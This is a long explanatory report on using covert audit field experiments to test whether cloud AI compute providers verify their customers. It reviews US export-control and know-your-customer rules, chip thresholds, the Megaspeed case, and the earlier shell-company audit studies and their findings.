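# Testing whether cloud compute providers know their customers: audit field experiments

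## What is a know-your-customer audit of compute providers?

A know-your-customer audit of compute providers is a study in which researchers pose as ordinary buyers, contact firms that rent out AI chips, and record whether each firm tries to identify them. Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination in hiring and housing, and later used it to study firms that sell anonymous companies. Applying it to compute providers would be new.

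### Renting AI chips

A compute provider rents out computing power over the internet, which in this report mainly means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The chips stay in the provider's data center. The customer sends over software and data, and the provider bills by the chip-hour. When the provider supplies only the machines and leaves the software to the customer, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A company that sells access to a finished chatbot is not a compute provider in this sense.

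Buyers range from a student renting one chip for an afternoon to an AI company renting tens of thousands for months. Developers often rent because data centers cost so much to build (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the $180 billion cloud infrastructure market. That market includes ordinary servers and storage, so the figure is only a loose guide to who rents out AI chips.

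Customers can buy cloud compute in two ways. A small customer opens an account on a website, enters payment details and starts using chips on demand, often without dealing with a person. A large order usually goes through a sales team. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had in mind orders for thousands of chips costing tens of millions of dollars. Chips were scarce enough that such a customer had to ask in advance, and developers want their chips wired together in one cluster. Egan and Heim thought that providers might already run something like an identity check at this stage to make sure they got paid. The route matters a good deal for an audit because a salesperson can notice an odd email and ask about it, while a sign-up form mostly collects the same information from everyone.

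### A two-month-old company

Suppose a company writes to a provider's sales address and asks the price of renting a cluster of AI chips for three months. The public register shows that the company was formed two months ago, and it names one director but no owner.

Know your customer (KYC) is the practice or duty of verifying who a customer is before serving them. Banks have done this for decades under laws against money laundering. In this case the provider could ask for proof of incorporation and the director's passport, which would establish that the company exists and that somebody signs for it. But the director may be an agent who signs for many other companies too. The provider still wouldn't know the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls the company. Egan and Heim use a definition from a US Treasury rule, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a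 company, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly.

The buyer may be a shell company, which has no real business of its own and is often quick and cheap to form. It may also be a start-up that has done little so far beyond hiring a lawyer. The two look much alike from the outside, so it is more useful for the provider to ask questions than to refuse the sale. Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect each beneficial owner's full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, check the answers against official registers, and ask in general terms what the chips are for.

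### Why identify the buyer?

One reason is export control. In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but left those companies free to rent the same chips in somebody else's data center. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, pointed out that rented chips are in principle easier to control than exported ones. Nobody can recall an exported chip or see how it is used, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time. But the provider has to know which customers to cut off. The department's remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 makes this pressing. According to BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.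 It requires a license for data centers that give "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To tell whether the rule applies to a two-month-old company, a provider has to know who the company's parent is.

Misuse is an older worry. Allison and Triolo trace the American push for cloud KYC to a January 2021 executive order that told the Commerce Department to write rules making US cloud firms verify their foreign customers. The order followed the SolarWinds break-in, in which hackers linked to Russia got into government networks, partly through cloud services. The concern was that hackers would launch attacks from rented servers, and it had little to do with AI.

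Another purpose of KYC is to oversee large training runs. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so the firms that rent it out can see who is attempting it. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already called for KYC on these grounds when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme in 2023. The scheme sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's chips perform, initially near the number used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. They would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and identify any customer before it crossed. Above the threshold, they would verify owners, keep records and report high-risk cases to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Below it, Egan and Heim suggested at most a light check. They opposed a blanket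 ban on Chinese customers, arguing that it would reduce American firms' market share and push China towards its own supply.

Critics object first on privacy. The scheme gives technology companies their customers' home addresses and identity numbers, and some of that information would reach a government that may not be the customer's own. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets, and feared that the American plans would "reinforce American dominance". Egan and Heim reply that the provider needs only billing data and identity papers and never has to look at a customer's code. That seems right about identity, but the reply is weaker on the purpose of the rental. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can ask about the purpose but can hardly verify the answer without looking at the code.

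Another objection is cost, especially for small firms. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They answer that a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers, all able to afford it. This answer holds as long as the threshold stays far above ordinary use, though they expected the number of developers above it to grow. It would not apply to a rule that covered a small provider's everyday orders.

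Egan and Heim found displacement the hardest objection to answer. If American providers ask questions and others do not, customers who dislike the questions, including law-abiding ones, will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim accept that a country acting alone would face this problem over time. They propose a common standard among allies, backed by the threat of withholding chip exports and modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards.

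All of this assumes that providers would carry out the checks. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice a provider that did not, and they suggest rewards for whistleblowers and active investigation. In their account of banking, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Heim and colleagues found that the American and European AI rules of 2023 and 2024 also lacked practical means of enforcement, such as randomised spot checks.

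### Audit studies, from hiring to legal compliance

An audit study measures how firms treat a buyer or applicant by approaching them without telling them it is a test. In the classic form, researchers train two people, one Black and one white, match them on everything else they can think of, and send both to apply for the same job or ask about the same flat. In mystery shopping, a tester acts as a customer and sometimes makes a purchase. A correspondence audit is done in writing, so researchers can control the wording and vary it exactly. A field experiment is any study that randomly varies something in a real setting to find its effect. This includes a correspondence audit that randomly assigns the applicant's name, but not mystery shopping where the tester tells the same story in every shop.

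By 1970, researchers in Britain were using written applications to study the treatment of minorities. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. For most advertisements they sent four, two stronger and two weaker, and in each pair they randomly gave one résumé a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. Because the names were random, nothing else about the résumés can explain the gap.

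Bertrand and Mullainathan used written applications instead of live testers for reasons that also apply to renting chips. No two testers are identical, and an unnoticed difference within a pair can account for the result. Testers know what the study is about and may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected answer. They are expensive, which keeps samples small. But with written applications, Bertrand and Mullainathan could measure only callbacks, not hiring or pay. Similarly, a provider's friendly first reply doesn't show that it would sign a contract, and the identity check may come later.

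One side result of the study bears on compliance. Employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity" employers treated Black applicants no more favourably than other employers did. The same was true of federal contractors, who face stricter anti-discrimination rules. A declared policy, or even a legal duty, was a poor guide to how employers treated applicants.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman took the method used to study discrimination and applied it to whether firms follow the law. They posed as consultants and asked 1,264 firms in 182 countries to set up a company confidentially, which international standards forbid. Equal treatment is a good result in a hiring study, where the two applicants are equally qualified, but a bad one in a KYC study, where the buyers differ in risk and the standards call for firms to notice the difference.

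### Why not ask the providers?

A questionnaire would be less reliable than an audit, though it would be cheaper and would deceive nobody. A firm that skips its checks has good reason to claim it does them, because admitting the truth could bring legal trouble and would look bad in any case. The firms that respond are also likely to be the ones with something good to report.

Direct evidence of this comes from company formation. In *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) sent covert requests for an anonymous company to nearly 4,000 corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies for clients. They later put similar requests to the same providers in an open survey, with informed consent. The two methods produced different substantive results, and a comparison of answers and response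 rates suggested that both selective participation and a wish to look good played a part. This is the closest study to the case of compute providers because it concerns businesses and an identity rule.

An experiment in Milwaukee shows how large the gap between what employers say and what they do can be. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent male students to apply for 350 entry-level jobs, some with a drug conviction on their résumés, and telephoned the same employers months later. On the telephone, over 60 percent rated themselves at least somewhat likely to take on an applicant with a drug conviction, but only 17 percent of the white applicants with a record and 5 percent of the Black ones had heard back.

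Pager and Quillian also concluded that an employer's answer on the telephone did not predict that employer's behaviour. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, reanalysed the data and found that the sample was too small to rule out even a strong link between the two. Employers who said they were more willing to hire people with criminal records may therefore have been more willing in practice. The reanalysis does not overturn the average gap between what employers said and what they did, although part of that gap may arise because an employer willing to hire someone with a record can still prefer another applicant. For compute providers, this suggests that a survey might help to sort stricter firms from laxer ones, but would probably overstate the overall rate of compliance.

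### Two questions in one study

An audit of compute providers can measure how often they check buyers and whether they check riskier buyers more. Neither result determines the other. If providers ask for identification from 90 percent of established firms and 90 percent of two-month-old companies with no visible owner, they check most buyers, and the difference between the two groups is zero. The difference is also zero if they ask only 10 percent of each group. If they ask 10 percent of the established firms and 40 percent of the obscure companies, they are responding to risk but still not checking most of the riskier buyers.

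If a rule requires providers to identify every customer above some threshold, the relevant measure is the overall rate at which they do so. Anti-money-laundering standards add a risk-based approach, which requires closer checks on riskier customers than on safer ones. For that requirement, the relevant measure is the difference in checks between the two groups.

The difference between the two groups is also more reliable outside the study than the overall rate. The overall rate depends on which firms the researchers wrote to, what the email said and how busy the sales team was that month. These circumstances affect the difference less because buyers are assigned to firms at random, so both groups face them alike. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers called back fewer applicants of every kind after 11 September 2001, but the gap between white and Black names stayed the same.

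## What must compute providers check, and what is known of their practice?

An audit has to score providers against a stated rule, but as of December 2026 American law provides only part of one. No federal rule requires compute providers to identify every customer. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it. Providers can consult guidance from May 2025, though it was written mainly for companies that sell chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers only large amounts of compute for customers with ties to certain countries.

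### The 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposal would have required every American IaaS provider to run a customer identification program, a written procedure for finding out who its foreign customers are. The text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A provider would first determine whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, it would not have to do anything more. Otherwise, before opening the account, it would have to collect the customer's name and address, the places where the customer would use the service, the means of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses the customer connected from. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners and the country under whose laws it was formed.

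The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and make sure its foreign resellers ran a similar program.

This rule would be convenient to audit. It sets no minimum order, and its definition of an IaaS product includes free trials, so it would cover a foreign student renting a single chip. The checks also come before the account opens, so a researcher can observe them without renting anything. However, a provider could let a customer use an account on restricted terms while it finished checking, so an account that opened in five minutes wouldn't by itself prove a breach.

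The department asked for comments by 29 April 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. AGORA lists the proposal as not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. The proposal was written to carry out the January 2021 executive order on cloud identity checks and a broader October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The duty to identify customers comes mainly from the 2021 order, so the department could probably still finalize that requirement.

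### Red flags for chip sellers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs that a buyer may be evading chip controls, along with checks companies should make on new customers. BIS wrote it for exporters, and compute providers appear in it mostly as the exporters' customers. One warning sign is an IaaS firm that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also suggests that the seller get a written statement from such a firm that it is not giving anyone access to train AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A provider can sign that honestly only if it has asked its customers where they are headquartered. The guidance therefore puts some pressure on providers to do KYC, but only through their suppliers and only when they buy chips.

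The two-month-old company described earlier would show several of these warning signs. BIS tells sellers to be wary of a company with little or no online presence, or one whose headquarters or ultimate parent they cannot determine. It suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business license and checking that the order fits their line of business. It also tells sellers to check the date of incorporation, and gives "after October 2022", when the chip controls began, as an example of a date to note. Every AI company less than four years old now fits that description, so an honest start-up would look suspicious too.

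A firm that ignores this advice does not break a rule, since BIS presents it as best practice and suggestion. But ignoring it may count against the firm later, because BIS warns that exporters "may not self-blind", and a warning sign that a firm saw and ignored is evidence of what it knew. The guidance also restates some binding law. An American company may need a license before it performs any service that it knows will help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if it also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This control has no minimum number of chips, but it applies only when the provider knows what the customer will do with the model, which it seldom does.

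### How the remote-access rule works

For most of the cloud's history, American export law did not regulate the rental of computing power. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

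The US government has tried several times to widen its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it. In March 2026 the government withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, in September 2024 and January 2026, to bring remote access directly under export-control law.

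The November rule achieves the same result by requiring a license for the chips rather than the rental, as set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a license before shipping advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will supply a significant volume of compute to a covered company. If the data center takes on such a customer later, the change of use counts as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs the license. Morrison Foerster add that an operator needs one even if it had no part in the original sale.

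The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes the rule's purpose as controlling compute in foreign data centers. A provider whose chips are in Texas would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if the customer is in Shanghai. An auditor would need to know the location of a provider's chips as well as its office.

The license requirement also depends on "knowledge", which under the export regulations includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. A provider that never asks its customers anything can therefore still be in breach, though not automatically, because BIS has long advised exporters that they have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag. The new rule seems to require more.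 BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centers, which must find out whether anyone in the covered countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. How much diligence is robust for a small and unremarkable customer is a matter of judgement, which an auditor would have to make before calling a provider non-compliant.

The ultimate-parent test covers a customer if its own headquarters, or those of the company at the top of its ownership chain, are in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. It therefore covers a Singapore company whose parent's parent is headquartered in Shanghai. Checking the director's passport would not reveal that parent, since the director may be Singaporean. A beneficial-owner check comes closer, but it identifies a person, while an ultimate parent is a company. A Singapore start-up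 owned by a private investor in Shanghai might have no Chinese parent company. The due-diligence wording still covers it, since it refers to ownership by "persons" in those countries, but it is less clear that the provider would need a license.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that recommends products to online shoppers or posts to social media users. A provider relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, which Egan and Heim concede it can hardly verify.

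### Twelve million TPP in chips

The rule counts compute as significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's speed by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Nvidia lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, without a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised figure. Each H100 therefore has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The same calculation from Nvidia's figures for an older and a newer chip gives the following.

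| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP | Eight chips as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 0.3% |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 334 | 2.4% |

A cluster of 758 H100s is a large purchase but well short of what a leading AI company uses. Running day and night at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need a little over two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside estimates attribute to GPT-4's training. That puts the rule's threshold well below the one Egan and Heim proposed. It is also low compared with BIS's own guidance of May 2025, in which the agency singled out data centers of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, it will allow fewer chips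 with each faster generation.

The control may count chips for each customer separately or for all covered customers together. BIS's summary refers to compute provided to "an entity", in the singular. Morrison Foerster describe a total for covered "companies", taken across a single data center or across linked data centers that share work and data as a unified whole. They advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. If the count does run across customers, 95 covered customers with eight H100s each would put a provider over the threshold, even though each was far below it. To calculate that total, the provider would need to know every small customer's ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the counting method to be key issues for comment.

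The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but BIS may still change it, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. An auditor would have to specify in advance which version of the rule applied on which date. The dates also make a before-and-after study possible.

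### Duties from elsewhere

American sanctions apply to compute rentals of any size. The Treasury can fine a provider for serving someone on its sanctions lists even if the provider did not know who the customer was, which gives providers a good reason to check names against the lists. But a provider that checks no one violates the sanctions only if it serves a sanctioned person.

Some chip export licenses now carry a KYC condition. In January 2026 the department stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (Miller Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). The terms published in the Federal Register (2026) require the chips' final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. American law thus in effect requires a Chinese cloud firm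 that receives the chips to screen its own customers. The remote-access rule may spread such conditions further, because it adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the department can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

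Other countries have stricter rules on basic customer identification. In April 2022 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centers and cloud providers to register each customer's validated name, address and contact details, the purpose of the rental and the customer's ownership pattern, and to keep this information for at least five years. The order applies however few chips a customer rents. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to obtain a user's real identity before providing services such as internet access and domain registration, and Chinese cloud firms ask for identity papers before renting out servers on the mainland. A worldwide audit could not apply a single legal standard, since a salesperson's failure to ask who a customer is might be lawful in Virginia but unlawful in Mumbai.

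### Eight chips and an unknown buyer

Suppose the two-month-old company rents a standard server with eight H100s from an American provider with a data center in Singapore. It pays by card, and the provider asks for nothing else.

The provider has probably broken no American rule. The 2024 proposal, which is not law, would have required it to collect and verify the company's details. The 2025 guidance only advises checking the company's age, ownership and website. Eight H100s come to about 127,000 TPP, around one percent of the remote-access threshold. The rental could matter under that rule if the company had a Chinese parent, the provider's other covered customers already took up nearly all of the remaining 99 percent, and the provider had reason to know it. Sanctions law would matter if the company were on a sanctions list.

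Audits therefore need to distinguish weak screening from non-compliance. If an audit found that 80 percent of providers would rent out eight chips without asking any questions, it would show that screening is weak, but not that 80 percent of providers violate the remote-access rule. To test compliance with that rule, researchers would have to ask about renting several hundred chips in a foreign data center, on behalf of a company whose parent might be in a covered country.

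Small orders are still worth studying because a hacker who launches attacks from rented servers does not need 758 H100s. A government could also use the screening rate on small orders to estimate how much would change if it finished the 2024 rule.

### What providers say they do

Much of what outsiders know about providers' practice comes from their sign-up pages and contracts. A typical large provider asks a new customer for a name, an email address, a phone number that it confirms with a code, and a payment card. Many also give new accounts little or no access to the most powerful chips, and require customers to request more and explain why they need it. In the standard terms, the customer promises to obey export law and declares that it is not under sanctions.

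These steps screen customers to some degree, but most serve another purpose. A card check helps establish that somebody will pay. A cap on new accounts limits the damage from stolen cards and rations scarce chips. The customer's promise about export law is the closest of these steps to KYC, but the provider need not verify it. BIS's guidance relies on similar statements, although it adds that sellers should review the answers for errors and warning signs, and that a customer's unwillingness to sign may be a warning sign.

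Providers' checks on customers who place large orders are harder to observe from outside. Egan and Heim supposed that providers check these customers to make sure they will pay. This is plausible, since a contract worth millions calls for a credit check, which may well reveal the parent company. But a provider has little commercial reason to look further if the customer pays in advance.

Nobody has published a measured rate for either kind of order. The 2024 proposal would have helped, because it had sections on reporting identification programs to the department and on assessing compliance with them. Without it, the government has no regular source of such figures. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) similarly criticizes the remote-access rule for leaving open how the government will measure whether its enforcement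 succeeds.

### Megaspeed and the rentals in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power, is the case that comes up most often in discussion of the rule. Bureaucracy Times describes it as under investigation and suspected of involvement in possible export-control violations. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the company and found no reason to believe that anyone was diverting its chips. None of these accounts is a finding by a court or a regulator.

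The link between the case and the rule is also weaker than some coverage suggests. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Megaspeed and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause. *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" firms using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

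Accounts of Megaspeed tend to conflate two suspicions. One is that chips physically went to China, which would have been illegal without a license. The other is that Chinese companies remotely used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, which was generally lawful before 19 November 2026 unless the provider knew of a military or weapons use. No study of how providers treat new customers could detect the first, because it concerns where the hardware is.

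Other reported rentals in the region involve remote use. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, which the company rented through a Malaysian-registered firm. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian telecoms company's data center. Neither arrangement was illegal on its face at the time. The Indonesian one would probably need a license under the new rule, since 2,300 such chips come to about seven times the threshold.

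As far as the reporting shows, the seller knew who the buyer was in most of these cases. The INF Tech arrangement involved a named company with a known address in Shanghai, and an identity check would have changed nothing because the law allowed the deal. Nvidia knew it was selling to Megaspeed. The open questions were who was behind Megaspeed, who used its chips and where the chips ended up. In the Malaysian case, the contract named a real, registered company, which could have supplied a certificate of incorporation and a director's passport on request. A provider would have found the Chinese company only by tracing the ownership upwards or asking who would be using the servers.

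A provider could therefore ask every customer for identification without asking about the parent company or the use of the chips, which are what the remote-access rule is about. An audit that recorded only whether the provider asked for a passport would give that provider a perfect score, so it would need to record each of those other questions separately. Even then, the audit would reveal little about deals in which the provider knows who the real customer is and goes ahead anyway, because researchers posing as strangers will not be offered such deals.

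## What did the shell-company experiments do and find?

In the late 2000s, firms that form and sell companies were in much the same position as compute providers are now. Some 180 countries had accepted FATF standards that required authorities to be able to find a company's beneficial owner, but nobody knew how often these firms asked who the buyer was. Jason Sharman, a political scientist then at Griffith University in Australia, tried to find out by trying to buy companies himself.

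### A first attempt with 54 firms

In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) wrote under his own name to 54 corporate service providers in 22 countries, describing himself as a consultant who wanted confidentiality and low taxes. Consulting fees are a common disguise for bribes, so a careful firm had some reason to ask questions. Of the 45 firms that offered to form a company, 28 wanted official identification, typically a notarised copy of a passport, and 17 wanted only details such as an address and a credit card number. The companies he bought without proving his identity included an English one, which cost £515.95 and took 45 minutes of online forms.

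Sharman found that firms in rich countries were less likely to ask for identification than firms in tax havens, contrary to the usual view that tax havens sold secrecy and rich countries policed it. In rich countries, 13 of the 17 firms that gave a usable reply asked for no identification, including all four in the United States, compared with 4 of 28 in tax havens. A journalist at NPR, the American public radio network, found the same pattern in 2012, when a firm in Belize checked the customer's identity and one in Delaware did not, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016).

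Four American firms are too few to say much about the United States. Sharman also found his firms through magazine advertisements, a trade directory and the top of Google's results, so they were larger and more visible than most. Because every firm received the same request, the study could not show whether firms treated risky buyers differently. But using his real name let Sharman follow the conversations through to the final step, which later studies could not do. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) points out that no firm asked for one thing in its first reply and something else at the end. That is good evidence that firms, in this trade at least, follow the document requirements they state by email.

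### The first global round

Sharman then joined two other political scientists, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, to repeat the exercise with thousands of firms and randomised emails. They first reported on it in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Allred and colleagues, who analyse part of the same experiment, date the fieldwork to between March 2011 and July 2012.

No list of sellers existed, because many countries let anyone form and sell companies. The researchers made one by searching Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar terms for every country in the world. They found 3,773 firms: 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. This method misses firms without websites. Allred and colleagues plausibly expect these firms to be laxer, which would mean that the study understates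 the problem, but this is untested. The search also included many American law firms that may never form companies for foreigners.

The researchers invented 21 consultants, all men, with common names from their supposed home countries. Eight came from small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand, and served as the placebo, the low-risk profile with which the study compares the others. Eight more came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan and Equatorial Guinea, and said they worked in government procurement. Four were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. The last was American. Because each of the first three profiles covered several countries, a scandal in one country would not spoil the comparison.

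All the consultants made essentially the same request. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. They said that their business was growing, that they wanted to limit their liability and reduce their taxes, and that they valued confidentiality. The researchers had learned from interviews and trade conferences that these were ordinary reasons for buying a company. The researchers varied the wording because two firms that compared emails would have recognised identical ones. Allred and colleagues count 33 versions. The researchers then added the sentences they wanted to test, such as a mention of the FATF rule or an offer to pay extra. The experiments had 12 conditions, including the placebo.

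The researchers assigned the emails at random within each type of country, and separately for law firms and specialist company-formation firms. This technique, called blocking, prevents one kind of email from going by chance to an unusual number of, say, American law firms. If a firm did not answer within about a week, the researchers wrote again. If it answered without mentioning documents, they asked about them. Firms generally received two approaches, at least three months apart to reduce the risk that they would notice the study. Once the researchers had their answer, they thanked the firm and said their needs had been met. They bought nothing, because signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime.

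Two people then independently coded each exchange as one of five outcomes, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement. A firm was compliant with the FATF standard, as the researchers read it, if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. It was partly compliant if it asked for identification but accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any identification. One non-compliant American firm wrote, "We don't need a whole lot of info from you." The other two outcomes were a refusal and no reply.

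The fullest count is in Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

| Outcome | Approaches | Share of all approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61.1% | – |
| Refusal | 747 | 10.5% | 27% |
| Compliant or partly compliant | 1,418 | 19.8% | 51% |
| Non-compliant (no identification) | 616 | 8.6% | 22% |
| Total | 7,146 | 100% | 100% |

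Compliant and partly compliant replies were about equally common. Partly compliant and non-compliant replies together made up 48 percent of replies, and journalists covering such a study tend to prefer this combined figure for how many fell short of the standard. Silence is harder to interpret, because the firm may have ignored the inquiry to turn away an unwanted customer, which is called soft screening, or nobody may have been reading the inbox.

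Earlier accounts give a higher total of "more than 7,400" approaches. The 2012 report gives 7,466, while Findley, Nielson and Sharman's later book, *Global Shell Games*, and Zimmerman's research brief, *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, both give 7,456. The most likely explanation is that these totals count the emails sent, while 7,146 counts only the approaches with a coded outcome. The American figures fit this explanation, since the 2012 report lists 3,021 approaches to American firms but outcomes for only 2,996, which is the American total in the 2022 paper. This accounts for only 25 of the roughly 300 missing approaches, so some of the gap remains unexplained. Either total gives a non-compliance rate between 8 and 9 percent.

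A non-compliant reply was not necessarily illegal. The FATF standard is addressed to governments, and some, including the US government, did not regulate the firms that form companies. An American firm that asked for nothing was therefore undermining a standard its government had endorsed, possibly without breaking any American law.

### The Dodgy Shopping Count

Findley and colleagues summarise their results in a Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of firms a buyer must approach to get one offer without an identity check. If each approach independently has the same chance *p* of producing such an offer, the count is 1/*p*. In the first round, 616 of 7,146 approaches produced one, so *p* was 0.086 and the count is 11.6. The 2022 paper gives it as 11.

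Under the same assumption, the probability that a buyer who sends ten emails gets no offers is (1 − 0.086)¹⁰, or about 0.41, so the buyer has a roughly 60 percent chance of at least one offer. About half of buyers would have an offer by their eighth email, and about one in ten would still have none after 25.

These odds assume that the approaches are independent, as they would be if a buyer picked each firm at random from the researchers' whole list. A real buyer would probably write to several firms in one country, which face the same regulator and have similar habits. If the first firm insists on a passport, the second is likely to insist too, so ten emails may give little better odds than two or three. The odds also rest on an average of places with very different rates. At the rates the researchers found, ten approaches to tax havens would give about a 33 percent chance of an offer, and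 ten to rich countries about 75 percent.

The count also depends on what the researcher treats as a failure. Findley and colleagues count only a non-compliant offer as a failure, so silence and requests for an uncertified scan count in the firm's favour. Allred and colleagues also treat requests for an uncertified scan as failures, since a scan is easy to fake. This raises the failure rate in their part of the data to about 25 percent, so a buyer would need only four approaches on average.

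### Tax havens, rich countries and the United States

The large study confirmed Sharman's early result. In the 2012 report, the Dodgy Shopping Count is 25.2 for tax havens, 12 for developing countries and 7.8 for rich ones. The 2022 paper gives a count of about 10 for the OECD. The 2012 figure is probably lower because it leaves out the main American sample of 1,722 firms, which the researchers tested in a separate experiment with a count of 10.9. Including that sample would raise the 7.8 to roughly 10.

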